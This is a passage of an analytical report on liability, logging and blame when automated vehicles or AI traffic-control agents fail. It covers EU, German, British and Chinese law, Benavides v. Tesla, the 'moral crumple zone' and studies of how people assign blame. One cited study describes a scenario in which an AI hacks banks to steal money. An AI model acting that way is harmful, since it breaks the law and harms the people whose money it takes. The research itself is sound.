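The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not careless. It also counts software as a product, whether or not it is part of a vehicle, so it covers a traffic-control agent as well as a self-driving car.

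A transport authority that develops an agent for its own use counts as the manufacturer. So does an operator that substantially modifies a supplier's agent outside the supplier's control and puts it into service. Retraining a dispatch agent on local traffic might count as a substantial modification if it changed the agent's performance in a way the supplier had not foreseen and increased the risk.

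Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and loss or corruption of data they don't use for work at all. The patient could therefore claim, but a haulage company whose lorry waited at ramp B could not.

Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Under Article 9, once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the defendant must disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, so a supplier might have to explain its log as well as hand it over.

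Under Article 10, a court presumes that the product was defective if any of these is true:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction during ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage.

The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

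A supplier that never recorded when commands ran has no record of this to disclose, so the first presumption may not apply. The second might, because a recital in the directive's introductory text says that it covers products that lack the legally required means to log their operation. The logging duties in the EU's AI Act could therefore matter in compensation claims once they apply to road traffic.

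The right to disclosure has a serious gap for traffic control, because it covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. If the patient sues the supplier while the road operator holds the logs, the patient must use national court procedures to get them from the operator. The logs may also be gone by then, because a claimant has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, while the AI Act lets an operator delete its logs after six months unless other law requires longer.

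Under Article 13, a supplier whose product was defective can't reduce what it owes the patient because the officer also made a mistake, although it may be able to recover part of the money from the operator afterwards. Only fault by the patient, or by somebody for whom the patient is responsible, can reduce the payment.

### Germany, Britain and China

Germany's Road Traffic Act has some of the clearest rules on who can see a handover record. Section 63a requires cars with highly or fully automated driving functions to store the time and position whenever control passes between driver and system, the system prompts the driver to take over, or a technical fault occurs. After an accident, the car's keeper must make these data available to people who need them for a legal claim. The retention period is normally six months, or three years if the car was in an accident.

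For vehicles that need no driver, section 1g adds a longer list of data to record, including commands received from outside the vehicle. A German court could therefore find a traffic-control command in the vehicle's record, although the Act doesn't require the control room to keep its own copy.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the time of a handover decisive in criminal law. While an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat has immunity from most offences that arise from the way it drives. The immunity ends if the car requests a takeover and the time allowed to respond runs out. A company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the car drives itself, and it commits an offence if it withholds safety information or provides false information. The government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.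 The Act regulates vehicles and the companies behind them, so it does not cover an agent that closes ramps.

In China, the Civil Code makes producers liable for defective products and other parties liable mainly when they are at fault. The Code could apply to a traffic-control agent, though a court is less certain to treat software sold by itself as a product. Under Shenzhen's more specific 2022 regulations on intelligent vehicles, if the vehicle is at fault, the driver pays, or the owner or manager if there is no driver. Whoever pays can then recover the money from the producer or seller if the vehicle was defective. A national pilot scheme launched in November 2023 similarly makes the organisation that uses the vehicle pay first.

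Shenzhen also allows police determining responsibility for an accident to rely on data from roadside equipment and supervision platforms, once they have verified it. A control room's records could therefore be evidence about a car, even though the regulations don't set out who pays when the control room's own agent fails.

| Law | What it adds | Does it reach traffic-control software? |
|---|---|---|
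| EU directive | Disclosure by the defendant, presumptions of defect | Yes |
| German Road Traffic Act | Access to handover data after an accident | Only commands that a vehicle receives |
| Automated Vehicles Act | Immunity that depends on who was driving | No |
| Chinese Civil Code | General liability for defects and fault | Probably, but less clearly for software alone |
| Shenzhen regulations | Order of payment, use of verified data | As evidence only |

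### The missing data in Benavides v. Tesla

These questions arose in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a trial over a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S and using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. He dropped a phone, bent to look for it and drove through a junction at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

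The car's computer sent Tesla a "snapshot" of its data within moments. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla's system confirmed receipt and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do.

Angulo and the Benavides family began asking for the crash data in May 2023, but Tesla said it could not find a snapshot. In August 2024 they obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, which had kept them since the crash. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot and found that Tesla had received it in 2019.

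The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data and asked the judge to decide the case in their favour without a trial. In its *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions*, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) found too little evidence that Tesla had acted deliberately. It called the failure to find the data negligent and ordered Tesla to pay the costs of recovering and testing it. The plaintiffs did have some basis for their suspicion. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, a manager on the Autopilot team testified that somebody at Tesla had probably acted to delete the company's copy.

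Even after both sides had the data, they disagreed about what it proved. A video made from the snapshot showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph, the car would cover those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that an attentive driver would have had time to react. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending.

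Both arguments fit the data, because the snapshot shows what the car detected but not what a reasonably safe car should have done about it. To decide that, the jury had to consider three features that the plaintiffs said the car should have had: a limit on where Autopilot would work, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, 2026).

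### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to McGee. It awarded $243 million against Tesla, of which $200 million was punitive damages. Tesla's share of the compensation was a little over $42 million. If Florida had a rule like Article 13, McGee's fault would not have reduced Tesla's liability to the victims, and Tesla would have owed the full compensation of roughly $129 million. (The EU directive does not itself provide for punitive damages.)

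Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that McGee alone had caused the crash, by accelerating while looking for the phone, and that evidence about the missing data had unfairly turned the jury against the company. The judge refused, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict, Insurance Journal (2026) reported in February. Tesla has appealed, and the Chamber filed its brief in support in July 2026.

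Nobody can know how much the missing data affected the jury. But Tesla's lawyer called the snapshot "amazingly helpful" to the company's defence, so Tesla had good reason to produce it early. An operator that loses a log could similarly damage its credibility with a jury, even if the log would have helped its case.

Another fatal crash led to a 2026 dispute over design records. Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* reports that the family of a 19-year-old asked a Florida state court to end the case in their favour, claiming that Tesla had repeatedly refused to hand over records of underbody impact tests. According to Electrek, the judge had already found that Tesla broke a 2023 order to produce test documents after its lawyer told the court it had produced them all. The case is relevant to agents because crash logs do not contain such tests, which can show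 what a manufacturer knew about its design.

### The case for detailed logs

Detailed logs can protect the person on duty. In the invented incident, the full record shows that the officer was not to blame for ramp B, but a basic log could make the officer look responsible if the agent had used the officer's login.

Logs can also protect a supplier from an unfounded claim. After a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator fully and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Without the pedal data, it would have been much harder to tell whether the driver or the software had accelerated.

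The deterrence argument is that people take more care when they know that others can trace their choices. This applies to managers who change settings as well as to officers and drivers. The Chamber adds that if manufacturers must pay for reckless misuse, they may stop offering features that make most drivers safer. Accurate records of misuse would help courts avoid that outcome.

Deterrence works only if the person could have acted differently. Punishing an officer for missing a command that was on the screen for two seconds won't help the next officer react faster.

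### The moral crumple zone

The opposing argument is that a log makes some causes much easier to see than others. It records the exact second when an officer clicked or a driver pressed a pedal, but usually not what happened in a design meeting two years earlier. An investigator who searches the log for errors may therefore find mostly those made by operators.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Part of a car crumples to protect the people inside, and the nearest human similarly absorbs the blame for a failure of the wider system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) quotes Elish's analysis of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way its certification recognised, so only the pilot could be said to have malfunctioned. Log categories could have the same effect if an operator's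 software has an error code for "late human response" but none for "confusing alarm".

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) explains that the first cause observers notice is often the nearest operator's failure to intervene, even when that operator is not the most culpable party. It also warns that the operator is often the easiest party to sue. That danger should be smaller in a control room where the employer is liable for its staff's actions.

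Criminal cases partly support both sides. After the Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide but did not charge Uber, although the NTSB criticised its supervision. The driver pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023. After the collision over Überlingen, a Swiss court convicted four managers of the air navigation company in 2007. Their case concerned how the company had staffed the control room and planned the night's maintenance, which a log of the controller's commands would not have covered.

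### Experiments on who gets the blame

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether people take account of a driver's ability to intervene. Each of their 250 participants read one story in which an automated car suddenly asked the driver to take over, the driver failed and the car crashed. Depending on the version, the driver had been paying attention, using the car's screen or daydreaming.

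Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less aware of the situation and therefore less able to avoid the crash, but did not blame them less. On a 100-point scale, they gave the driver about 65 points more responsibility than the car and 56 more than the manufacturer. They blamed a driver whose mind had wandered about as much as one who had chosen to read the news.

This suggests that better records may not make blame fairer by themselves. The participants understood the information they were given about the driver's limits, but it hardly affected their judgement. However, they were reading short invented stories, and nobody explained to them how badly people supervise automation. A jury can hear experts on that subject for days, and the jury in *Benavides* assigned a third of the responsibility to the manufacturer.

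People don't always blame the machine less than the human. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about a human and an AI that stole money by hacking banks. When one gave a general instruction and the other chose to hack, participants saw the hacker as the greater cause, whether it was the human or the AI. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), participants often blamed machine drivers as much as human drivers in similar roles. People may therefore blame whoever acted last or made the visible mistake, which in a takeover is usually the human.

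In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how responsible supervisors themselves feel. In a simulation, 274 people watched a delivery drone get into ten critical situations and had seven seconds to choose what it should do in each. The software showed six actions but let people choose from all six, four, two or only one of them. The last situation always ended in a crash. People with one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

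This suggests that a control room with an "approve" button and no alternative may produce a complete record of approval by somebody who doesn't feel responsible for the decision. Adding an obviously useless second option isn't enough, and Faas and colleagues warn designers against such pseudo-choices. However, people with only one option made the best decisions. An operator that needs to limit people to one option for safety should accept that the person who clicks is not really the decision-maker.

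None of these experiments gave people an actual log, so they don't show whether a fuller log would change how people assign blame. A researcher could test this by giving two groups logs of the same accident and including the design decisions in only one group's log. Until then, operators should at least link each agent's settings to a record of who approved them, why, and which alternatives that person rejected. An investigator tracing a command would then find the design decision as well as the officer's click.

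### Separating safety investigation from blame

Aviation deals with part of this problem by keeping safety investigations apart from legal proceedings. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main international treaty on civil aviation, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents. The annex also restricts the use of cockpit voice recordings and witness statements for other purposes. A court can get them only if the competent authority decides that the benefits outweigh the likely harm to future investigations.

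A controller who misunderstood a screen can help investigators fix the screen by admitting the mistake, but may stay silent if a prosecutor can use the admission.

US law similarly bars the NTSB's official accident reports from trials over damages, but allows its staff's factual reports. According to Midpage's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2025), the judge in that case excluded the NTSB's reports before the trial.

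Separating safety investigations from decisions about blame protects what people say much better than it protects machine data, because a court can usually order an operator to hand over its own log, whatever the safety investigators do with their copy. The separation can also frustrate victims, who may read a thorough official explanation of an accident and still have to prove its cause in court. A Chinese investigation that explains the accident and assigns responsibility in one report avoids this duplication, but it gives witnesses more reason to be careful about what they admit.

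Police investigate most road accidents, so road operators seldom have an equivalent system. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act introduces one for self-driving vehicles by creating inspectors whose role does not include establishing blame or liability. An operator could apply the same principle to its own reviews by promising not to use honest accounts of mistakes to discipline staff, except in cases of gross negligence or deliberate harm. It should tell staff that the promise would not bind the police or a court.

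### When the record watches the staff

Records that could clear a duty officer of blame also let a manager watch that officer all day. To establish when the officer noticed an alarm, an operator might record the officer's gaze, voice and every click. Pilots' unions have long opposed cameras in cockpits, partly because they fear that employers would use the recordings to discipline pilots or that the public would see them after a crash.

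Surveillance could also make the records less useful. If managers rank officers by how quickly they approve plans, an officer who needs 45 seconds to read a plan will learn to approve it sooner. If every takeover leads to an interview, officers may leave the agent in control for too long. In both cases, the statistics would improve even though officers were supervising the agent less well.

In Germany, an employer with a works council needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. EU data protection law also requires a specific purpose for collecting personal data and limits its use for other purposes. An operator in any country could follow these principles by agreeing with staff in advance who may open a recording and why. It could delete gaze and sound recordings within days unless somebody reports an incident, and keep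 the approvals and commands for years. Officers should also have access to their own records, since they may need them to dispute an accusation.

### What a complete record leaves to judgement

Even if everyone accepts the full record of the invented incident, a court still has to decide whether each party took reasonable care. One well-known test comes from a 1947 US case about an unattended barge in New York harbour, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. Judge Learned Hand suggested that failing to take a precaution is negligent if

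B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that making every takeover cancel waiting commands would cost £30,000. If there is a 2% chance that a surviving command will cause a serious injury during the system's life, and the loss would be £4 million, then P × L is £80,000 and the operator should have paid for the change. Logs of earlier takeovers can improve the estimate of P. They can't put a price on a brain injury, and many courts don't reduce reasonable care to a formula at all.

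Foreseeability depends on what people knew or should have known before the accident. If waiting commands had survived takeovers in three earlier drills, the operator would struggle to call C3 a surprise. A supplier's advertising can matter too, because it affects how people use the product. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the court's opinion in *Benavides* mentioned a 2016 Tesla video containing the line "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons", which makes McGee's actions look more foreseeable. But Florida law requires jurors to judge a design by the knowledge available when the manufacturer made the product, which protects Tesla from having its 2019 car judged by later knowledge.

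The court must also decide whether the person had a real chance to intervene. The duty officer took control twelve seconds before C3 ran. Even if the console displayed C3, the officer may have had little chance to find and cancel it in that time if it was one of forty commands in a list. The best evidence would come from testing other trained officers in the same position. If eight out of ten also missed the command in a drill, the court would find it hard to call this officer careless. It would also find it hard to excuse the operator if the operator already had that result.
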